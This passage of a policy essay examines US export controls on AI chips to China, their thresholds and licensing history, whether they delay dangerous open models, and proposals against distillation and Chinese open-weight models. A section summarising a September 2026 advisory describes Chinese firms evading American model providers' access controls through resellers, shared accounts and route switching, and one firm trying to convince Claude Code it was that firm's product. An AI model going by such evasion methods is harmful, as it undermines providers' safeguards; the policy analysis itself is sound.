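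The main measure is total processing performance, or TPP. To get it, BIS multiplies the number of operations a chip can do each second, in trillions, by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H200 does about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers:

TPP of the H200 = 1,979 × 8 ≈ 15,830

The H200 is half as fast on 16-bit numbers as on 8-bit numbers, but its total processing performance (TPP) is the same for both because TPP multiplies speed by bit length. A chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more needs a licence to be exported to China, and the H200's TPP is more than three times that.

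A manufacturer could get around this limit by selling several small chips in place of a big one. BIS therefore also calculates a chip's performance density, which is its TPP divided by its area in square millimetres. The H200, at about 814 square millimetres, has a density of about 19. A chip with a TPP as low as 1,600 needs a licence if its density is 5.92 or more. Looser limits apply to some chips in between.

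| Chip | TPP | Memory speed (gigabytes a second) | Treatment for China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 296 × 8 ≈ 2,370 | 4,000 | Below the 2023 limits; licence required by letter from April 2025 |
| Nvidia H200 | 1,979 × 8 ≈ 15,830 | 4,800 | Case-by-case review since January 2026 |
| AMD MI325X | 2,615 × 8 ≈ 20,920 | 6,000 | Case-by-case review since January 2026 |
| Nvidia B200 (Blackwell) | 4,500 × 8 = 36,000 | 8,000 | Presumed refusal |

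Nvidia designed the H20 for China, with a TPP just under 2,400, where one of the intermediate limits begins. But TPP doesn't measure memory speed. A chip running a language model spends much of its time fetching weights from memory, so the H20, which is slow at arithmetic but has fast memory, was much better at running models than at training them. In January 2026 BIS added memory speed to the test for lenient treatment. Its rule (Federal Register, 2026) allows case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory speed below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The rule lists the H200 and the MI325X as examples, and the MI325X falls so narrowly within the limits that BIS probably set them to include it.

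### Licences and chipmaking equipment

BIS decides on each license application with other departments, and the presumption it starts from matters a great deal. Most companies don't apply under a presumption of denial. When BIS moved the H200 to case-by-case review, it expected that change alone to add about 100 applications a year.

The rules also depend on who owns the buyer. A Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese company faces the same presumption of denial as its parent, or stricter treatment, because the January 2026 change didn't extend to Chinese-owned buyers outside China. Under the foreign direct product rule, BIS can also control goods made outside the United States if they depend on American technology or software. This includes the H200, which the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures.

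China could eventually escape the chip controls by making its own chips, so the October 2022 rules also restricted chipmaking equipment. BIS required licences for tools going to Chinese factories that made advanced processors or memory, and for Americans who helped run such factories. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the most important tool, the extreme ultraviolet lithography machine, which prints the finest circuit patterns. Equipment controls therefore depend on cooperation from allied governments, and the Dutch government has kept these machines out of China since 2019.

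In December 2024 BIS tightened its rules on advanced computing, supercomputers and chipmaking equipment, and began to control high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory used beside an AI processor. Chip controls have an effect within months because they limit what Chinese developers can buy now. Equipment controls take years to have an effect, but they also keep chip controls effective for longer by making it harder for Chinese suppliers to produce alternatives to chips such as the H200.

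### From the first limits to the country tiers

The 2022 rules covered a chip only if it was fast at arithmetic and also exchanged data quickly with other chips. Nvidia kept the arithmetic speed, slowed the connections, and sold the modified chips in China as the A800 and H800. When BIS revised the rules in October 2023, it dropped the connection test and added one for performance density, which measures processing performance relative to chip area. The official reason was still mainly military, and BIS argued that the first version had left gaps. Nvidia then released the H20. Engineers can design chips to fit any published limit, but the 2023 revision did have some effect, since the H20 was far weaker for training than the H800.

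The Biden administration's last attempt, BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), extended licensing to the whole world. It sorted countries into three tiers:

- The United States and 18 close allies could buy chips almost freely.
- Most other countries got a fixed allowance, which BIS counted in TPP, so that each approved licence used up part of it. The standard allowance was 790 million TPP through 2027, or about 50,000 H200s.
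- China and other countries under American arms embargoes remained shut out.

One reason for the middle tier was the risk of diversion, since a chip sold freely to a third country could end up being used by a Chinese customer. The White House gave another reason in January 2025, warning that powerful AI in the wrong hands could help with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and mass surveillance. It also wanted the world's AI to run on American technology.

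In May 2025 the Trump administration said it would not enforce the tiers. BIS said they stifled innovation and insulted dozens of friendly countries by giving them second-class status. The administration promised a replacement but had not produced one by the end of the year.

### The H20 and the H200

The Trump administration was stricter than its predecessor at first. In April 2025 it told Nvidia that exporting the H20 chip to China would require a licence. According to Nvidia, officials worried that the chips might end up in a Chinese supercomputer. Nvidia took China out of its financial forecasts, but its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said a trade agreement that reopened the market would be "a great bonus", as Fortune (2025) reported that June. China controlled the supply of rare earths, metals that American manufacturers need, and a deal on those seemed most likely to lead to looser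 chip controls.

In July 2025 the administration promised to license the H20, which it had restricted in April, and officials linked the decision to the rare earths talks. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick also argued that selling China older chips would keep its developers dependent on American technology. In August Nvidia agreed to pay the government 15% of its revenue from the sales. The chip hadn't changed since April, so the reversal is hard to explain by a new assessment of what it could do. Sales barely resumed, partly because Beijing discouraged purchases.

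On December 8, 2025, after meeting Xi, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers, with 25% going to the government. By the measure BIS uses, the H200 is more than six times as powerful as the H20. Trump said the sales would support American jobs and benefit taxpayers without harming national security. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) reports that the chips travelled from Taiwan through the United States, where they incurred a 25% import tariff, before going on to China. The government probably collected its share this way because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports. The payment does not reduce any danger the licence is meant to control.

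BIS attached other conditions in January 2026. An exporter had to certify that the sales would not delay orders from American customers or take up factory capacity needed for them, and total shipments to China could not exceed half of what it had shipped to American customers. An independent American laboratory had to test samples from each shipment. The Chinese buyer had to screen its customers so that nobody on a prohibited list could use the chips remotely. BIS put no conditions on what the buyer trained, whether it tested its models for dangerous abilities, or whether it published the weights.

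### Renting chips abroad

The rule that took effect on November 19, 2026, restricts Chinese companies' use of rented American chips in data centres abroad. According to Morrison Foerster, an exporter needs a licence if it knows its chips will go to a data centre anywhere that provides "significant" compute to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China or another arms-embargoed country.

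"Significant" means more than 12 million TPP in total. The H200 figure above makes that number easier to picture:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,830 ≈ 758 H200s

For B200s, the limit is about 333 chips. Neither number of chips is nearly enough for a large training run. If each of the 758 chips sustained 400 trillion operations a second, a run of 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in the abandoned rule on model weights, would take more than ten years. The limit is low enough to cover many companies that only want to run models for their customers. BIS also adds together data centres that share work over a network, so an operator can't stay below the limit by splitting a large cluster between two buildings.

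The rule contains three further changes:

- Chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand now need a licence because of the risk of diversion, with an exception for customers that have an American parent company.
- Data centres that already served Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days to get a licence, which takes them to February 17, 2027.
- A data centre that switches to Chinese customers later can also need a licence, even if it bought the chips for another purpose.

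BIS also made claims about the legality of earlier rental arrangements, and Morrison Foerster calls those claims contestable. The bureau is taking public comments until January 19, 2027, so it could still change the limit.

The timing had a lot to do with politics. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) describes the rule as the first policy response to the scandal around Huang, who had resigned days earlier amid questions about Nvidia's dealings with the Singapore firm Megaspeed. Unusually, BIS announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule. The rule's stated purpose was to stop companies from using rented chips to get around the limits on shipping them, which is a reason to extend the older rules but not a new reason for having them.

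### H200 sales and the defence bill in December 2026

Nvidia can still legally export H200s to China, but it has stopped doing so. Sales were slow to follow the approvals. In July 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had arrived (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). Kessler had been pressing staff to approve sales faster, according to three people cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*. The first deliveries, to ByteDance and Tencent, came in August. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reported that each company's US allowance was thought to be up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside mainland China.

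On November 17 Colette Kress, Nvidia's acting chief executive, said the company had sold $2.4 billion of these older-generation products to China in the quarter ending October 25 and was no longer shipping them. She did not say why shipments had stopped. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters report, adds that Washington had approved ten Chinese buyers and several large internet companies had obtained about 10,000 H200s each. Around 600,000 more were in storage in Hong Kong because Beijing, which wants to reduce its reliance on American chips, had withheld permission for large imports.

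These figures are hard to reconcile. If all 600,000 chips had been part of that quarter's sales, they would have cost $4,000 each, far too little. At about $30,000 each, $2.4 billion buys 80,000 chips, closer to the number delivered to the internet companies. Most of the chips in Hong Kong probably belong in another quarter's accounts or had not yet been paid for. The deliveries still matter because one company's 10,000 H200s amount to about 158 million TPP, 13 times the limit above which a data centre abroad needs a licence to serve Chinese customers.

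Three chip bills are close to becoming law as part of the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill. House and Senate leaders agreed to include them, and then on December 3 Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval they needed, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). The bills are in the House's final text. As of December 9, Congress was expected to pass them within days, according to *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (The Business Times, 2026).

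The AI Overwatch Act would block sales of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell generation to China for at least 18 months. BIS already refuses such sales by default, so the act would mainly stop the administration from changing its mind, as it did over the H20 and H200. It would not affect the case-by-case policy for the H200, which is a generation older than Blackwell. The Chip Security Act, as introduced in 2025, would require exported chips to include a way to confirm their location. The Match Act covers chipmaking equipment such as ASML's.

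Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so measures that might fail alone have a better chance as part of it. But leaders can still drop them late in the process. In 2025 Nvidia, with White House support, got a similar chip measure, the Gain AI Act, removed. The politics have changed since then. At Scott's hearing, members of both parties asked Huang, who was chief executive again by December, hostile questions about whether Nvidia had knowingly let chips reach China, which the company denies. Beijing had already objected in July, when the three measures entered the bill, that they threatened global supply chains, according to *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026).

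### How far the official reasons concern safety

| Measure | Military use | Surveillance and human rights | Economic or technological lead | Catastrophic misuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First rules, 2022, revised 2023 | Main reason | Also cited | Secondary | Only as weapons programmes of the Chinese state |
| Country tiers, January 2025 | Cited | Cited | Cited | Cited |
| H20 licence, April 2025 | Implied by the concern about supercomputers | Not cited | Not cited | Not cited |
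| H200 policy, January 2026 | Limits on users | Not cited | Main reason | Not cited |
| Remote access, November 2026 | "National security", unspecified | Not cited | American leadership | Not cited |

Only the country tiers relied much on safety in the strict sense, meaning the danger that someone other than a rival army will use AI to cause a disaster. They were also the only measure to control model weights, and the administration never enforced the tiers. The 2022 rules' concern with weapons of mass destruction is harder to classify, because a biological or nuclear weapon is catastrophic whoever builds it. But BIS was worried about China's own weapons programmes, which don't need a downloadable model with its refusals removed.

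By January 2026 the stated aim was to keep America's "technological superiority". The conditions on H200 sales fit that aim well, since they keep sales to China from delaying American customers' orders and keep China's supply smaller than America's. They would make little sense as protection against catastrophic misuse.

The senators at the December hearing argued in the same terms. Scott described a race that the United States had to win and said it was not "some esoteric debate about open or closed systems", according to Hendrix's *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (2026). Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat, wants to rein in AI development generally, but she set that question aside and argued for chip controls as a way to keep American technology away from the Chinese military. The safety argument for chip controls comes mostly from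 outside the government, above all from Anthropic. Controls adopted for military reasons could also reduce other dangers, but their official texts offer almost no evidence on whether they do.

### The case for selling, and the reply

Huang has argued for years that the controls weaken the American position they are meant to protect. He said in October 2025 that about half the world's AI researchers are in China and that it is a mistake not to have them build on American technology. Fortune (2025) reported that, by his count, Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to zero. In an April 2026 interview transcribed by The Transcript Desk (*Jensen Huang*), he warned that the United States risked giving up developers, technical standards and long-term leverage. Nvidia has an obvious commercial interest in this argument, but the controls can push Chinese developers away from American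 technology.

One argument against banning chip sales to China is that a ban helps to create a competitor to Nvidia that will make the ban useless. AI developers write much of their code for CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, and moving that code to another company's chips takes work. Chinese developers have little reason to do that work while they use CUDA. If they can't buy Nvidia's chips, they buy from Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers, and their engineers spend their time fixing the problems in Huawei's software. Huawei can then sell a better product in the rest of the world.

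In *Statement of Jensen Huang*, Huang (2026) told the Senate that America should always get the most advanced chips first and have access to more of them than any other country. The January 2026 rule followed much the same principle, so he disagrees with many supporters of controls about how large the US lead over China in access to chips should be.

Supporters of the controls reply that China can use the chips to train models now, while the leverage that sales are supposed to give the United States is only a hope. Scissors and Wong (2026), in *The Nvidia Fiasco Is an Opportunity for Congress*, argue that Washington can't claim it wants to win the AI race while protecting loopholes for China to exploit. Leverage is also hard to use, because China's dependence gains the United States nothing unless it threatens to cut China off, and each threat gives Beijing another reason to build its own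 industry.

The events of 2026 support the critics' case on the H200. Selling chips to China creates dependence only if China is willing to buy them, and Beijing left hundreds of thousands in Hong Kong rather than let its companies come to rely on them. Beijing was also partly responsible for the fall in Nvidia's Chinese market share from 95% to zero that Huang described. James reports that Chinese chips had taken over the domestic market by the time the first H200s arrived. This supports Huang's prediction about rivals, but it also suggests that late sales of an older chip won't reverse the change.

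However, Chinese developers' dependence on American chips lasted longer under the controls than Huang's argument implies. Four years after the first rules, they still wanted the chips enough to rent them in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. Their dependence may have lasted only because the controls had gaps. If the new rule ends most of the rentals, developers will have a much stronger reason to move to Chinese chips, and that will be a fairer test of Huang's argument.

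Neither position is much of a safety argument. CUDA ties developers to Nvidia when they train and run models, but other people can convert published weights to run on different hardware. Selling more chips to Moonshot or Z.ai might preserve a market for American chips, but it would give the US government no control over a model once either company had released it.

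## Whether chip controls make dangerous open models less likely

The best-known safety argument for chip controls comes from a statement Dario Amodei wrote for Anthropic in July 2026. Amodei's main fear is that an authoritarian government, most likely China's, will build more powerful AI than America's and use it for lasting military superiority or for repression at home. That danger doesn't depend on whether anyone publishes the weights, and the worst model might be one that a company trains in secret and hands to the Chinese army. His second concern is the misuse of powerful models, including open ones. Amodei writes that chip controls help with this "indirectly" by hampering the training of models that American law can't reach.

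Military superiority depends on who is ahead, while misuse depends on what a downloaded model can do, whoever made it. If China slowed down while American laboratories sped up, the American lead would grow, but criminals might get a dangerous model just as early. For open models, the argument therefore needs five claims:

1. A dangerous model takes more advanced chips to build than Chinese developers can get at home.
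2. The controls keep those chips from them.
3. The shortage delays the first dangerous open model from anywhere, not only the first Chinese one.
4. Somebody uses the delay to prepare.
5. The controls don't do greater harm elsewhere, for instance by making it harder for Washington and Beijing to cooperate on safety.

### How much compute a frontier model needs

Anthropic supports the controls, but it has published figures that complicate the case for them. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed that laboratories set common limits on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text before its later training. Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), replied with the figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that set new records, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to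 train, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). Kaplan attributes this to rapid progress in algorithms.

In *backslashN's Shortform*, a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong (backslashN, 2026) called the news really bad for any plan to slow the spread of AI by monitoring compute. Vladimir Nesov replied that whether it is depends on how much compute the more dangerous abilities need. Kaplan's "most" leaves room for exceptions. Nesov guesses that Fable 5 took about 3 × 10²⁶ operations.

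The table shows how long runs of those sizes would take on different numbers of Nvidia H200 chips, assuming the owner could link all the chips together and each sustained 400 trillion operations a second.

| H200s | Where the number comes from | Time for 10²⁶ | Time for 3 × 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 758 | Limit for data centres abroad that serve Chinese companies without a licence | 10 years | 31 years |
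| 10,000 | Approximate deliveries to each of several Chinese internet companies | 9.5 months | 2.4 years |
| 100,000 | Reported American allowance for each buyer | 29 days | 87 days |
| 600,000 | Chips in storage in Hong Kong | 5 days | 2 weeks |

A company with 10,000 H200s could therefore train a typical 2026 Claude model in under a year if it knew Anthropic's methods. But it doesn't know them, and it would also need chips to work them out. A training run of 10^26 operations takes about 69 million chip-hours, which would cost roughly $170 million at $2.50 an hour. Josh You of Epoch AI reports in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure from July to September 2026. One such run would be less than 2% of that. Much of the rest presumably goes to serving customers, but much also goes to experiments.

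*R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, by the economist Tadepalli (2026), uses a simple formula from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45. Research compute is the compute used for experiments. With the same staff, a laboratory would progress at 73% of the speed with half the compute (0.5^0.45) and at 45% with a sixth of it. The exponents are rough, and a laboratory can also learn from other people's papers, but the formula shows how a shortage of chips can slow the search for methods that need fewer chips.

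Some of those methods also work better at large scale. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an example with invented numbers, in which one technique saves a tenth of the compute in small runs but makes very large runs four times as efficient. A developer short of chips may gain less from such a technique, even after reading about it.

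So the first claim holds only in a weaker form. Chips still matter a great deal for reaching the frontier, and Kaplan ranks compute as perhaps the most important resource for AI research. But repeating what the frontier did a year ago takes far fewer chips, and an open model can be dangerous without being at the frontier.

### How the chips get through

A smuggler typically buys servers through a front company in a third country and ships them on to China. Amodei calls this smuggling "rampant", but nobody knows its scale very precisely. Renting was easier, since until November 2026 a Chinese company could train on American chips in Malaysia or Singapore, at least arguably within the law.

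Rented chips are a less serious safety gap than smuggled ones. A smuggled chip is as hard to recall as a published model, but a rented chip stays in a data centre whose owner wants more American chips and so has a reason to obey American rules. The November rule is meant to use that leverage.

Rhodium Group forecasts that strict enforcement would raise the American lead in compute from sixfold to twelvefold. If American compute is the same in both cases, strict enforcement would halve the compute Chinese developers will have in 2027. These rough figures suggest that the controls keep most chips out even without strict enforcement.

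China is also causing some of the shortage itself. The United States had approved the 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong, but China declined to let them in. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, take this reluctance as evidence that China isn't putting the race to the most powerful AI above everything else, because a country that was would take the better chip. They may be right, though Beijing could also be accepting a year or two of slower progress to build up its own chip industry. Either way, it's hard to credit American controls with a shortage that China could largely end, and quickly, by letting the chips in.

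### How long a shortage delays a model

Algorithmic progress turns a shortage of chips into a delay. Suppose that the compute needed for a given ability falls to a third each year, and a developer's stock of chips doubles each year. Its effective compute then grows sixfold a year. If a government halves its supply, the developer needs ln 2 / ln 6 years, or about 4.6 months, to make up the difference. If its stock of chips did not grow, it would need 7.6 months.

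These numbers are large compared with the current lag in hacking ability of about half a year. Chips also don't seem to be the only thing that determines that lag. By the same formula, a developer with a sixth of the compute should be a full year behind, but the best Chinese open models are closer than that. This is partly because the sixfold figure compares whole countries, while American compute is split between several rival laboratories and their customers, and partly because Chinese developers can copy other developers' work.

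American open models limit how much chip controls on China can delay dangerous open models. In early December the best Chinese open model was about three months behind the best closed models in general ability, on Raschka's measure, and Amazon's Ergo was about six months behind. If every Chinese open model vanished, criminals could still use Ergo, so the controls can't delay the best open model by much more than three months unless American developers also hold back. The limit would be higher if American open developers depend heavily on Chinese models as a starting point, and it may differ for hacking, where nobody has published a comparable figure for Ergo.

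A three-month delay can still be valuable. In the earlier example of software flaws, it averted half the total harm when defenders fixed 20% of the flaws each month.

### How distillation works

Distillation gets round part of the need for chips. In the form that matters here, it works like this:

1. The developer collects many questions on the skill it wants, such as programming problems.
2. It sends them to a stronger model and saves the answers, with the intermediate reasoning if the service reveals it.
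3. It throws out bad answers, for example by running the code.
4. It trains its own model to predict the saved answers, one word fragment at a time, as in ordinary training.

Training a weak model on a stronger model's answers saves computing power by skipping trial and error. In reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches a model to solve problems, the model attempts each problem many times and the training strengthens whatever worked. If a weak model succeeds once in 50 attempts, it needs about 50 answers to get one good example. A stronger model may provide one at the first attempt, on chips that the stronger model's owner paid for.

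Much of the recent progress comes from this stage. Radar Digital reports that three successive Claude Sonnet models had nearly the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal index of ability. Anthropic's Jacob Klein told Fox News that distillers are seeking these gains.

A lab that copies another model through distillation still needs a good model to start from, and training one takes trillions of tokens (word fragments) and a lot of chips. Amodei accepts that distillation won't put China ahead, but thinks it can bring Chinese models to within a few months of American ones.

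Developers who distill a stronger model can also learn only from the answers it gives. It will answer programming questions freely, and a model that learns to program well also learns much of what hacking requires. But the stronger model should refuse most detailed questions about pathogens. Maldonado (2026) warns in *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill Before It Becomes Law* that a distilled model may inherit abilities while losing the safeguards. That worry is therefore more convincing for hacking than for biology.

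### The advisory of September 2026

Accusations against Chinese companies go back to 2024, when Microsoft researchers saw people with alleged links to DeepSeek taking large amounts of data through OpenAI's service, according to Just Security. The most detailed accusation is in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*, a joint advisory that the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI published on September 8, 2026.

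The agencies write that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai took billions of word fragments from American models in millions of exchanges, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. To get past the American companies' regional restrictions, the Chinese companies used resellers known as "transfer stations", and teams of developers shared premium subscriptions bought in bulk. When a provider blocked one route, their software switched to another. MiniMax also tried to convince Claude Code that it was a MiniMax product.

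The agencies go further and call distillation the core of these companies' work rather than a supplement to it. They infer this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, which isn't enough evidence. Billions of fragments are around a thousandth of the trillions used in pretraining. A model learns more from a good example than from an average web page, so a small share of the data could still matter a lot. But somebody would have to measure the effect, ideally by training the same model with and without the copied answers. Klein said that Anthropic couldn't precisely quantify the gains, although he called them "meaningful" and "substantial".

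Some of the details are also inconsistent. According to the agencies, DeepSeek used a list of American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. The list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025, long after the original R1. DeepSeek may have used them for later versions, but in that case the agencies have the dates wrong. The list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, which Moonshot could have used without a transfer station because OpenAI published it for anyone to download.

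DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai did not immediately respond, the Associated Press (2026) reported. MOFCOM called the claims groundless and distillation "a common practice". In July it had also denied that Chinese companies distilled American models while insisting that everyone distils, according to CSET's translation, *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*. Distillation is common, but a company does not need false accounts to distil its own models.

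Randy Xia, a Moonshot employee, gave the most specific reply after Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused the company in July of drawing on Fable to build Kimi K3. Xia said that Fable came out on July 1 and K3 on July 15, and joked that Moonshot must have set a Guinness record by training a frontier model in 15 days, according to Wallstreetcn's *白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼*. However, Anthropic first released Fable on June 9 and kept it online for three days before the Commerce Department's order, so Moonshot could have had about 17 days of access over five weeks. That is far too short to build a model from nothing, but possibly long enough to improve one that was nearly finished.

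In July, outside researchers were sceptical of the US claims of IP theft because they saw a lack of evidence, and some credited K3's technical innovations (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*). The September advisory gives enough detail about methods to make large-scale copying very likely, but it doesn't establish how good K3 would have been without the copying.

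The effect of chip controls depends on how much copying contributes to the short lag between closed models and comparable open ones. If copying explains most of it, the date of the next dangerous open model depends less on how many chips Moonshot has than on when an American company starts selling a comparable closed model.

### Proposals against distillation

Zhou describes new defences that Anthropic introduced in October 2026. The company stopped customers from editing a model's conversation history to draw out its reasoning, built a system to detect bulk copying, and began to charge for some malicious requests even when they returned nothing useful. Anthropic says it reduced the amount of reasoning that copiers could extract by 90 to 99% and banned tens of thousands of accounts. It also urged other American providers to do the same, because copiers will otherwise move to the least protected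 service.

Anthropic puts the rate of false alarms below 0.1%. If that rate applies to customers, a million honest customers could still trigger up to a thousand false alarms. This is tolerable if a false alarm just blocks a request. It's more worrying if providers follow the agencies' second recommendation and subtly alter answers when they suspect copying, because an honest engineer would then get worse code without knowing why.

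In August, four senators from both parties introduced S. 5252, the BLADE Act, to penalize "model extraction attacks". The U.S. Senate's *Blocking Large-scale Adversarial Distillation Efforts Act of 2026* (2026) would give the Commerce Department 180 days to determine which foreign companies and individuals had carried out such attacks, and the department would publish their names. Within 210 days it would have to add the companies to the Entity List, along with any subsidiary they own at least half of. The president would also have to freeze their property in the United States, though he could waive either penalty in the national interest.

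Being put on the Entity List would change little for companies that already can't buy the best chips, so the financial sanctions are the more serious threat. *Hagerty, Colleagues Introduce the Blocking Large-Scale Adversarial Distillation Efforts (BLADE) Act* (Senator Bill Hagerty's office, 2026) gives competitiveness and national security as the reasons for the bill. None of the four sponsors quoted there mentions criminals or terrorists misusing a copied model.

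The bill defines an attack to include using false credentials, evading access controls, or simply breaching terms that forbid customers to use a model's answers to train other models. Officials could infer a company's purpose from the volume of its requests, or from how closely their timing matched the development of its own model. Maldonado objects to a similar definition in a House bill because companies write their own terms and change them often, and would prefer one that requires both account fraud and systematic copying. The evidence would also come largely from American AI companies, which compete with the accused. Maldonado proposes a public summary of the evidence in each case, which seems the least a government should offer before it freezes a company's assets.

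Deterring distillation, or training a model on another model's answers, would complement chip controls, since developers with few chips gain the most from it. If Anthropic's defences work as well as it reports and other providers adopt similar ones, the lag should grow noticeably during 2027. That growth would be better evidence of how much distillation matters than anything published so far.

### Why a shrinking gap doesn't settle the matter

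Graylin and Rosenwasser, who are critics of the controls, write that the gap between American and Chinese models had narrowed after three years of tightening restrictions. Chinese open models went from under 2% of traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many different models, to about 61% of usage among the top models in 2026. They suspect that the controls sped this up by forcing Chinese developers to keep costs down.

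The traffic figures mostly reflect price, because a customer may well choose a cheap model that is several months behind. The gap has narrowed, but that doesn't show that the controls failed. Suppose Chinese models trailed by 12 months before the controls and trail by six months now. The controls gained six months if the gap would otherwise have closed completely, and nothing if it would have narrowed to six months anyway. Nobody observed the gap without the controls, and Graylin and Rosenwasser don't estimate it.

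Supporters have the same problem when they credit the controls with any remaining lag. Most of the evidence also comes from a period when the controls were weak, since Nvidia kept selling modified chips to China and chip rentals abroad continued until November 2026.

The behaviour of Chinese developers is more informative, and it suggests that chip controls have caused a real delay, probably of months rather than years, though it doesn't show exactly how long. These developers rented data centres across Southeast Asia and, if American agencies are right, organised elaborate schemes to obtain answers from American models. Companies don't usually pay to get around a limit that isn't holding them back.

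Just Security's *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory* argues more moderately that controls can impose costs and gain time but can't determine who leads in AI. This may be a correct criticism of American industrial policy, but the safety argument only requires that controls gain time.

### What happened with the time

Defenders have a mixed record of using extra time to prepare. South Korea's financial firms had about five months' warning before the break-ins, and many still had security deficiencies. The American chip rules set defenders no task or deadline. Any extra months defenders gained against hacking were useful only from about April 2026, when selected organisations got a closed model that could find security flaws on a large scale. In biology, where defences take years to build, the same months make little difference.

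Anthropic also sees chip controls as a way to let American laboratories slow down without China overtaking them. Pachocki proposes that each laboratory stop at agreed limits until it can understand and monitor its models well enough, and Kaplan also favours shared measures for pacing. Nesov mentions a large training run that Anthropic has postponed until January 2027.

So far there's more evidence of American laboratories speeding up. The research organisation METR estimates that OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen four to ten times faster since the start of 2026 than from 2022 to 2025, Radar Digital reports, although the models' abilities haven't accelerated to the same degree. If American laboratories use their lead to move faster, chip controls may preserve that lead, but dangerous open models may still arrive earlier because Chinese developers are following a faster leader.

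### Cooperation with China

Amodei also wants mandatory safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, and concedes that these would have to be global, with China's agreement. He is therefore asking China to cooperate on testing while trying to deny its companies chips. He thinks limited cooperation against AI-made biological weapons is still possible because China would suffer from a pandemic too. That is plausible, since governments have made arms agreements with rivals they deeply distrusted.

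Events in September 2026 give some support to both sides. MOFCOM threatened "resolute countermeasures" if Washington used distillation as a pretext to suppress Chinese companies. But the Associated Press reported the same day that AI governance was expected to come up in talks between Trump and Xi later that month. The dispute evidently hadn't taken the subject off the agenda, though it may have made an agreement harder to reach.

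China already requires a security assessment before a company offers a model to the public, and more than 700 models had completed the required filing by the end of 2025, according to Graylin and Rosenwasser. Those assessments also enforce political censorship, and passing one doesn't show that a model's weights are safe to release. But Chinese officials already have the power to delay a model's release, a power that an international testing agreement would require.

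The controls may damage verification more than goodwill. An agreement to limit training would probably rely on counting chips, and American officials know much more about where Nvidia's chips go than about where Huawei's go. The more the controls push Chinese developers towards domestic chips, the less Washington knows about how many chips they have. Kaplan's figures add to the difficulty, because a smaller training run is easier to hide. The controls do give Washington something to offer in return for inspections, but offering H200s gives it little leverage while Beijing leaves 600,000 of them in a warehouse.

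## Proposals to ban Chinese open-weight models in the United States

American law can't stop Moonshot or Z.ai from publishing a model, and a shortage of chips only slows them down. But many of the companies that download those models are American, and the US government can regulate them. Since early 2025, politicians and officials have proposed banning the use of Chinese models, discouraging it, or requiring companies to disclose it. News reports tend to call all of these proposals "bans". The bans that have taken effect cover only government systems, so private companies can still run any Chinese model.

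### What each measure could stop

A full use ban would make it illegal for a private company to run a Chinese model. Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, came close to proposing one in January 2025, days after DeepSeek's reasoning model became famous. His Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act would have prohibited the import of AI technology developed in China, with penalties under export law of up to 20 years in prison for wilful violations. Congress has not passed it. The import ban would also have been hard to apply, because once one copy of a model is on an American server, other Americans can download it without anything crossing a border.

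A 2019 executive order already lets the Commerce Department prohibit dealings in information technology from rival countries. In 2024 the department used this power to stop the Russian antivirus company Kaspersky from selling software and updates in the United States. It did not penalise customers who kept their copies, but the ban still worked because antivirus software soon becomes useless without updates. A downloaded model keeps working without them, so a similar order would leave existing copies as useful as before. The 2019 order also relies on the emergency powers statute, so the exemption for informational materials might protect model weights.

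Any ban would work best on American hosting services and on large companies, which have lawyers and auditors. According to Tom's Hardware's *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models*, a ban would miss copies on file-sharing networks, models running offline in private data centres, and models that companies have altered so much that nobody can tell which parts are Chinese.

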